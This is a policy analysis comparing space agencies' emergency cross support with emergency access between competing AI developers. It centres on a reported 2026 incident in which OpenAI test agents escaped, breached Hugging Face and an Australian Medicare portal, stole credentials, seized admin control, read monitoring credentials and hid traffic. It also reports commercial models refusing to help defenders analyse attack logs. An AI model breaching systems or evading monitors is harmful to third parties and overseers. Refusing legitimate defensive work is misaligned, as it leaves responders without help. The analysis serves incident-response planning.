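In 2014, the working group had to decide what agencies should expect of each other. It collected and compared the participating agencies' positions, then turned them into common recommendations. The message from Michael Schmidt that Harrison forwarded gives an early view of the difficult points.

Schmidt suggested that the IOAG could write guidelines for help without an agreement, or perhaps even a charter that would apply between members that had no agreement with each other. The finished procedure is more modest and offers spacecraft owners without an agreement only non-registered support.

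The procedure handles response time through levels of support, so each pair of agencies can choose its own commitment. Schmidt wanted the guidelines to state the limits on priority clearly, but the procedure leaves the helping agency considerable discretion over its own schedule. ESA chose to give Phobos-Grunt priority at Perth for several nights.

Schmidt's first reaction was that the initial support to rescue a satellite should be free. He added that this might depend on how long the owner needed help, and that the two agencies should settle the question between themselves. An hour at Goldstone costs NASA little compared with the value of an observatory. The weeks that ESA's stations spent listening for SOHO would be harder to provide for free, especially to an owner that had never helped in return.

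An owner may also be able to pay a company for help. In 2024 tests, ESA exchanged telemetry and commands with Solar Orbiter through a commercial dish at Goonhilly, according to ESA's *Solar Orbiter phones home via commercial deep space antenna* (2024). ESA was looking for extra routine capacity, but an owner could write emergency access into the same kind of contract, with a price and a response time. The working group has said it wants to involve commercial providers.

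The common positions do not bind the agencies. IOAG describes itself as a forum that develops recommendations, and it has to ask the Interoperability Plenary, the body that founded it, for specific actions. *The IOAG Recommendations on Spacecraft Emergency Cross Support* acknowledges this limit and proposes publishing the positions as guidelines for all the agencies. An agency can therefore support the procedure and still turn down a request. An owner that needs certainty has to sign its own agreement with a helper, as ESA did with NASA for Solar Orbiter.

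Voluntary guidelines were probably the most that such a varied group could accept, and they were enough for engineers to prepare stations, write down contacts and run exercises. AI developers could also start with voluntary guidelines, although a developer relying on a competitor under them would take a larger risk than an agency relying on a long-standing partner.

### Permission to transmit

A ground station can usually receive signals from a spacecraft easily, but it needs a radio licence to transmit, because a badly chosen transmission could disturb other satellites or radio users on the ground. The national or regional authority where the station is located issues the licence, which has to cover the spacecraft's frequencies. A station may therefore be technically able to save another operator's satellite but not licensed to transmit to it.

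The working group recommended that agencies obtain advance licences for entire radio bands, S-band (around 2 gigahertz) and X-band (around 7 and 8 gigahertz), at the stations most likely to help. It also recommended that agencies agree with their licensing authorities on a fast emergency process, in which the authority approves a named spacecraft and named stations for that emergency only. Both remedies avoid having to make the slowest decision during the emergency, but they require the authority to trust the agency with broader powers than it normally needs.

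International law is less restrictive. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications, sets the Radio Regulations that states apply to their stations. Under article 4.9, nothing in the regulations prevents a station in distress, or a station assisting it, from using any available means of radio communication to give its condition and location and to obtain or provide help. The working group concluded that no ITU rule stops a ground station from helping a spacecraft or an astronaut in a life-threatening situation.

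That reading is easiest to defend when people are on board. The ITU has a similar rule, number 30.2, in its maritime distress provisions, which are plainly meant to save lives at sea. An uncrewed satellite with a flat battery is a less obvious case of distress, though article 4.9 does not mention people.

Even on the generous reading, article 4.9 only removes obstacles in the ITU's own regulations. A national authority can still require a licence under its own law. According to the procedure's list of stations, some countries refuse to transmit without one under any circumstances, while others would transmit without one if the spacecraft were about to be lost. An owner choosing a helper before launch can take this into account, but one already in an emergency may find that the best-placed dish can only receive.

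### Who controls the spacecraft, and who pays for damage?

Transmitting the owner's commands does not change who legally controls a spacecraft. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has registered a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space, and the object's presence there does not change who owns it. ESA therefore gained no authority over Phobos-Grunt by sending it Russian commands. A helper that sent its own commands without permission would presumably be interfering with another state's spacecraft.

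The procedure's division of work between owner and helper fits this rule well. AI developers have no equivalent rule to rely on, because no treaty assigns a deployed model to one state, and copies of the same model may run in several countries at once.

Liability is more complicated because a rescue can go wrong. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes launching states pay for damage that their space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. For damage elsewhere, such as to another satellite in a collision, they pay only if they or people they are responsible for were at fault. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch, so a state does not become one by lending an antenna years later.

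The convention gives less guidance on disputes between the owner and the helper. For example, Petrel's helper might transmit too strong a signal and damage the satellite's receiver, or postpone a pass that would have saved it. The owner could blame the helper, who could answer that the satellite was already failing.

Agencies can avoid this dispute with a mutual waiver of liability, in which each side promises not to claim against the other for damage to its own property. The International Space Station partners adopted such a waiver in their 1998 agreement, with exceptions including wilful misconduct and claims by injured people. An agreement on emergency support could include a similar clause, but lawyers would need to write it before the emergency. Without one, a helper has to accept an uncertain liability or negotiate while the spacecraft's battery drains.

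The waiver also covers only the parties that sign it. If a rescued satellite hit someone else's spacecraft, that spacecraft's owner could still make a claim. Likewise, a waiver between two AI developers could not cancel claims by customers or other people harmed by a failed intervention.

States have a duty to assist astronauts in distress. The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) has called for clearer rules on accidents in low Earth orbit, and proposed that agencies agree a protocol covering when the duty arises, which party has to help, who is liable and who pays. No space treaty appears to create a similar duty to save an uncrewed satellite in orbit, so helping most spacecraft is voluntary.

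### Why agencies help anyway

An agency that helps usually gives up some antenna time and a few days of its engineers' work. Without help, the owner may lose a spacecraft that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the scientific data it would have produced, and the use of a control centre built around it. A dead satellite can also endanger other missions in the same orbit, including the helper's own. The working group adds that the sudden end of a mission affects staff, since a large team may have spent years on it.

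Agencies often share the scientific benefit of a mission too. NASA's office for American astronomers who used XMM-Newton sent them ESA's newsletter about the rescue. By lending Goldstone, NASA was protecting a telescope that its own research community depended on. Competing AI developers have fewer such shared interests, because a customer that one of them loses may go to another.

Agencies also expect to need help themselves. IOAG (2025) notes that the need for international cross support has grown since its first meeting in 2000. An agency may help in one emergency and own the spacecraft in trouble in the next. ESA's stations listened for SOHO in 1998, ESA borrowed NASA's Goldstone antenna for XMM-Newton in 2008, and it lent its Perth station to Russia in 2011. In ESA's *XMM-Newton talks again loud and clear* (2008), the mission's manager thanked NASA for the antenna. Agencies also trade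 station time outside emergencies, so one that refused a reasonable request could expect its partners to hold the refusal against it when it next asked for an antenna.

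## When would an AI developer need another developer's help?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes this as the first publicly documented case, confirmed by both companies, of a leading developer's models breaching another company's systems. The incident involved needs corresponding to all three kinds of emergency access. OpenAI had to regain control of its own models, Hugging Face needed somebody to stop another developer's model, and Hugging Face's engineers needed a capable model to investigate the attack.

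### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 problems that require a model to write working attack code for a known software flaw. OpenAI had switched off its customer safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month. The test included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their problems began searching other companies' services, including Hugging Face, for answers.

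Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
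| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff start stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces publicly that its models were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and used it as a base for the attack. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents also entered four accounts on four outside services. OpenAI therefore had several parties to warn, and many of them would probably not have belonged to an agreement between AI developers.

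### When each company noticed

It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which would mean Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The agents' last action was on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off their network access, so the Journal's account puts detection on Saturday 11 July.

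Both accounts could be right, since an alert may have arrived on Saturday and the full response may have begun on Monday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction, in which several monitoring systems produced alerts during the attack but nobody raised their priority or connected them. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. The agents, meanwhile, carried out 44% of their roughly 17,600 actions on that Saturday.

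OpenAI had earlier warnings than Hugging Face but acted on them less. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging notes with other agents through an internal server, and agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the same internal server, which went down. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July.

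The leaders handling the problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' notes were, although another team had seen them weeks before. The first missing contact was therefore between two groups at OpenAI, and no competitor could have supplied it. OpenAI also could have stopped the run on 27 June, but its staff judged that they didn't need to.

OpenAI did not notice its agents were inside Hugging Face at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened. The alert on 19 July was about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face.

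A spacecraft's owner declares the emergency, and OpenAI could not have done the same before 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack, told the public about it and reported it to the police.

### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission to defend its own network. Stopping the agents at their source was a different matter, because it didn't know whose they were. In its disclosure it could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model running on private machines. A list of emergency contacts at every AI developer would have helped only if Hugging Face had been willing to ask all of them the same question. It went to law enforcement instead. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that it had already called the FBI when OpenAI got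 in touch about the agents. (OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.)

On 17 July, OpenAI staff who had read about the attack asked whether the company was among the victims, but nobody on either side seems to have raised the possibility that it might be the source.

The answer came three days later, partly by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of its own incident. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same event (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and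 the same outside storage account.

It is unclear when Hugging Face found the server's name or whether anyone there recognised it. If the name was already in the files on 17 July, the two companies could have settled the question in their first conversation by comparing technical evidence. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have protected OpenAI, because the agents were still moving through OpenAI's research network and took over part of it two days later.

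Once OpenAI knew that one of its models had caused the breach, it told Hugging Face the same day and began permanently shutting down the tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising the collaboration. OpenAI had been able to stop the models all along, but no one had traced the breach to them, and neither company had a person whose job was to exchange evidence before anyone had accepted blame.

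### Regaining control at OpenAI

OpenAI came closest to being locked out of its own servers on Sunday 19 July. An alert from a monitoring tool arrived at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for that tool's sensors. Over the next few hours they gained administrator control of a cluster of research servers. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

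OpenAI still had control of the cluster after the agents gained control of it too. In the early hours of 20 July, responders could still shut down the programs the agents had started, remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and begin rebuilding the servers. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials to blind the monitoring tool, which would have made it much harder for OpenAI to know what was still running. One of Reuters' sources described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, but Reuters could not establish a link to this incident.

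Finding every copy of the model took longer than regaining the servers. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had only just identified. These copies were all on OpenAI's own systems, where it had full authority to search.

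OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models had behaved. None of the three competes with OpenAI to build models, and there is no sign that OpenAI needed anything from a competitor. A competitor's clean servers and engineers would have mattered more if the agents had locked the responders out or corrupted the monitoring. So far, the incident offers only weak support for a mutual rescue agreement, the form of emergency access most like spacecraft cross support.

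Most of OpenAI's changes since then are internal. It now uses software to monitor the models' written reasoning as well as their actions during more of its tests, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity. Under a new protocol, OpenAI will specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and who coordinates warnings to outsiders. It is also working on tools to stop all tests of a given type at once, or to end a test if nobody answers the page.

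If staff had treated that alert on 19 July as one of the most serious kind, the 30-minute rule would have required them to pause the tests at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight to catch this type of behaviour.

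These rules could also help outsiders who report a runaway agent, because until recently it was unclear even inside OpenAI who was allowed to stop one.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face's engineers first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

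The engineers switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. Hugging Face estimates that they did in hours what would normally have taken days. They used GLM 5.2 to break a simple code that the agents had used to disguise much of their traffic. A plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets they found after decoding. Without a capable model, Hugging Face might have left many stolen passwords in use, or at least taken longer to replace them.

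It is less certain whether the refusals also prolonged the attack. Hugging Face says they happened while it was analyzing the logs, which may have been after it had shut the agents out. According to Tom's Hardware, the Journal reported that the Chinese model helped end the attack.

By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. The Record says this lets Hugging Face use OpenAI's most advanced models with fewer restrictions. The access was useful for improving Hugging Face's defences, but it came about a week after the attack had ended, and from a different company than the one whose models had refused.

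Of the three kinds of emergency access, use of another developer's model is the best supported by evidence. A responder asked for it during a real incident, could not get it, and received something similar afterwards. The responder lacked a usable tool because nobody had checked its identity in advance. Anthropic could not have switched off its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be under attack, because an attacker would make the same claim. Space agencies have the same problem when they authenticate a declared emergency.

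Even if a competitor's model doesn't refuse to help, sending it the logs gives the competitor access to the data in them. Hugging Face's logs contained live credentials, and the company considered it an advantage of GLM 5.2 that the credentials and attack data never left its own systems. If Hugging Face had chosen a model hosted by OpenAI, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents were attacking it, and neither company would have known.

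A model that someone else hosts can also become unavailable. In June 2026, American export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that had arranged emergency access only to that model would have had no backup if an attack had happened during that time.

Hugging Face advises choosing and testing a capable model before an incident and being ready to run it on one's own machines. This resembles committed support, except that the helper has already provided the model by publishing its weights. The company is hardly a neutral source. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* notes that it is a big promoter of open models, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf has drawn the same lesson from the attack. Still, the advice worked in practice and required no agreement with anyone.

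A developer with its own leading model would have less need for either solution. It could run that model without the safeguards it applies to customers, unless the model itself was under suspicion.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had entered another organisation's systems a few weeks earlier. On 18 June, a research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

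Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task and accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later in September. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The damage therefore seems to have been small, though Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems. Albanese was angrier about the delay. He said it had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026), and told OpenAI's chief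 executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out about the Medicare breach. At the end of July it mentioned that its review of the Hugging Face attack was finding a few cases of models entering accounts elsewhere, so that review may have uncovered the breach. If so, OpenAI did not detect the breach for the first several weeks. If it already knew in June, the failure was that it did not tell the Australian government.

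Another AI developer could have done very little in either case. It would not have seen the agent's activity, and by September there was nothing left to stop. Services Australia needed a prompt warning from OpenAI, which had to know whom to warn. Even then, the response might not have been fast. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

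### Models still in testing

Both incidents involved research models that OpenAI was using internally. An emergency agreement limited to deployed models would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It probably would not have covered the GPT-5.6 Sol agents either. They shared a name with a commercial product, but OpenAI's own testers were using these copies without the product's safeguards.

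In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Like space agencies, each of these companies may need another's help one day, so each has a reason to help the others.

Models may be more dangerous in testing than in public use. When OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Developers remove such protections in some tests to find out the worst a model can do. Even so, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's admission, would require reports only of events outside structured testing.

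Developers could reasonably object to including these models, because the existence and abilities of an unreleased model are commercial secrets that they would especially want to keep from a competitor. But Hugging Face needed to know little about the model to connect the two investigations. On 20 July, the useful facts were a set of stolen credentials, the name of a server and a storage account. OpenAI could share those without revealing anything about how it had built the model or what else the model could do.

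## What access do competing developers give each other, and what prevents more?

Competing AI developers already warn each other about some dangers and test each other's models. At least one has let competitors use a model that was not available to the public. None of these arrangements requires a company to help a competitor in an emergency. The companies often blame competition law for not doing more, but liability and commercial interest probably matter as much.

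### Sharing warnings

The best-documented channel between the leading developers is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit organisation whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

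- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping to develop biological weapons

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as testing models and repairing the recipient's own systems. One of the nine covers incident response, but only the planning, so a company may use a competitor's warning to work out countermeasures in advance.

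In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum was judging its own programme and gave no figures. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very little is public about how the exchange works.

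The agreement would probably not have helped much in July 2026, because Hugging Face is not a member, although OpenAI is. The agreement's definition of a threat also concerns attacks on AI models, but in this case AI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A suspicious server name in Hugging Face's logs might not have fitted any of the three categories. The FMF plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading developers.

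According to the same FMF brief, published in May 2026, the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead the response to an incident. They may bring in outside lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. The list omits competing developers. Its entries are only examples, so it does not rule them out, but the omission suggests that two months before the Hugging Face attack, the members' own organisation did not think of them as an obvious source of help. OpenAI hired a security company and two research organisations in its response that July, which fits the brief's description.

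Full members of the IOAG undertake to provide cross support, but the FMF's members have agreed only to exchange information.

A later accord also leaves each company in charge of its own models. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

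### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, without needing the model weights. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models that would have blocked parts of the tests.

The companies published the results that August, and some were unflattering. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Competitors can therefore give each other unusually free access to a model for a stated purpose and tolerate criticism afterwards.

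The exercise covered only models anyone could already buy. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. They may also have wanted to keep those models secret. Either way, the exercise is a weak precedent for an emergency like the one in July 2026, when an unreleased model did most of the damage.

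Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude. Wired reported at the start of August 2025 that Anthropic had found OpenAI's technical staff using its coding tools, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5. Anthropic called this a breach of its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

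Anthropic ended OpenAI's commercial account after deciding that OpenAI had broken its rules, but said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. A developer that expects to need a competitor's model in an emergency would therefore be unwise to rely on an ordinary customer account.

### Terms that forbid learning from outputs

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. The companies mainly want to prevent distillation, in which a developer cheaply copies some of a better model's abilities by training its own model on the better one's outputs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information in 2026 about industrial-scale distillation by Chinese developers. The three companies are unlikely to drop these terms.

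Such terms could obstruct emergency access even when both sides act in good faith. Suppose developer A borrows competitor B's best model for two days to repair a flaw in A's software, and some of that software runs the servers where A trains its own models. By installing the repair, A uses B's output to help build a competing product. A's incident records will also contain thousands of B's outputs, and an engineer might later add those records to A's training data without knowing where they came from.

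B could waive its terms for the repair on the condition that A did not train on the outputs and deleted them afterwards, but B would find it hard to check that A had complied. The companies would also need to write the waiver beforehand, because neither would want to negotiate it while the attackers were still inside A's network.

### Lending a model to defenders

The nearest precedent for borrowing a competitor's model is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Before any wider release, Anthropic let selected companies use a preview to strengthen their defences. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to CEI, a free-market think tank in Washington. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so Anthropic was lending a valuable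 unreleased model to competitors.

OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, at the American government's request. It also runs the trusted access programme that admitted Hugging Face after the July attack. Such programmes check who the users are and what they do before lifting restrictions, so a responder that has already joined is less likely to face the refusals that Hugging Face's engineers faced.

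Trusted access is a little like acknowledged support for a spacecraft, because the two sides agree on permissions before they need them. However, the developer that owns the model chooses the partners and can presumably end the access. Anthropic also had its own reasons to lend Mythos. Flaws in Google's or Microsoft's software endanger Anthropic and its customers too, and the partners' repairs reduced the harm that Mythos could do after a wider release. A developer would have less reason to lend a model if doing so only rescued a competitor's business.

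OpenAI's charter makes a broader promise. Its "Assist Clause" commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and is close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with details to be worked out case by case. As Felstead points out, the clause gives no criteria for deciding which projects qualify. A competitor could hardly rely on it in an emergency, whereas the cross support procedure at least defines when a spacecraft is in trouble and whom to call.

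### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead argues that most safety cooperation, such as joint testing and the exchange of incident reports, would probably be legal.

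Helping a competitor recover should be one of the easier cases under antitrust law. If B lends A servers and engineers for three days, A's customers get their service back sooner and A stays in the market. Lending A a model for a repair doesn't remove any product from the market either. The companies would still have to avoid discussing prices, release dates and product plans, since sharing those could make it easier to collude.

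A promise to stop one's own model at a competitor's request is riskier because it could limit output. Felstead's analysis of coordinated pauses, in which several developers stop work on a kind of model after tests show that it is dangerous, suggests which arrangements antitrust law might allow. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement and raises little concern. A contract to pause together risks being ruled automatically illegal. A pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust law. By the same reasoning, A could cancel an abusive account after a warning from B as long as A decided for itself. A contract that let B switch off A's model would be much harder to defend.

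Companies cannot count on a good purpose to excuse a restriction on competition. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing to the Supreme Court that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court refused to weigh that argument against the loss of competition. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason why agencies should not trade competition for safety. An emergency agreement is therefore legally safest if it does not restrict competition.

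If the six FMF members promised to rescue one another but turned away smaller developers, a start-up might also complain that they had formed a club to protect their position. The space agencies largely avoid this problem because they offer non-registered support even to spacecraft owners that have no agreement with them.

### Why lawyers still hesitate

Even an agreement that courts would probably uphold can be expensive to defend. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases. In September 2026, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The case concerns an alleged slowdown, not help in an emergency,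 but it is unlikely to encourage lawyers to approve new agreements between the companies.

Companies have also had less government advice to rely on since December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Companies can still ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan. Just Security objects that an answer often takes months, too slow for researchers who have just found a danger. The delay matters less for emergency access, because companies would write that agreement long before they needed it.

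There is some direct evidence that legal caution limits cooperation. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. They were this cautious even though they have large legal departments, a signed agreement and a common opponent.

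However, the evidence comes mostly from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article was written by people who developed a proposal for an exemption and advised the sponsors of a bill based on the same idea. The article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that did not want to help a competitor could also use antitrust law as an excuse.

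Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Lehane considered collective safety more important than first getting an exemption. Antitrust law is therefore better described as a source of delay and caution than as a ban on emergency help.

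### The cybersecurity exemption and a proposed successor

American law already protects some emergency help between competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or provide "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation of a cybersecurity threat". An intruder on a company's servers would presumably count as such a threat, whether a person or an AI agent. If Anthropic had lent engineers to Hugging Face in July 2026, the exemption would probably have applied.

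The law is less useful when a model causes harm without attacking a computer system, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. It may also lapse soon. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap measure kept its protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035.

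The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced on 23 July, would create a similar exemption for AI. It would let companies exchange information or assistance to deal with certain AI security risks. It defines assistance to include "software, hardware, data, personnel, and other resources", which covers nearly everything one developer might lend another in an emergency. One of the risks is that an AI system substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down. The bill applies during training and testing as well as after release, so it would cover research models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

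To qualify for the protection, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. A company that received help would need internal controls to limit the use of that help for anything else. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal. Companies would also have to notify the Department of Justice in advance if they wanted to delay or limit AI development together, but not if they only exchanged information or assistance.

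A helper might still hesitate, because it would have to prove its good faith after a lawsuit had begun. Proving this should be possible if it lent servers for two days and kept a log of what its staff did. It would be harder if, six months later, the helper launched a product very similar to the other developer's.

It is unclear whether the bill will become law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record shows that the sponsors, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, also submitted their text as an amendment to the Senate's version, where it was left for possible later action. Kitson thought Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of the year.

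Much of the opposition concerns agreements to slow down AI development. The Trump administration has called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey also rejected a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers are weak evidence of their views on lending a competitor some servers. Because the bill covers emergency help and slowdowns in the same section, emergency help may fail along with the more controversial slowdowns.

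### Who pays if the help goes wrong

An antitrust exemption would not protect a helper from other lawsuits. Suppose developer B's engineers help developer A remove a runaway agent from A's servers and accidentally delete a hospital's records. The hospital could sue both companies. If B had copied the records to its own clean servers, it might also have duties under privacy law. A could promise to cover B's losses, but a company in the middle of a disaster may not be able to keep that promise.

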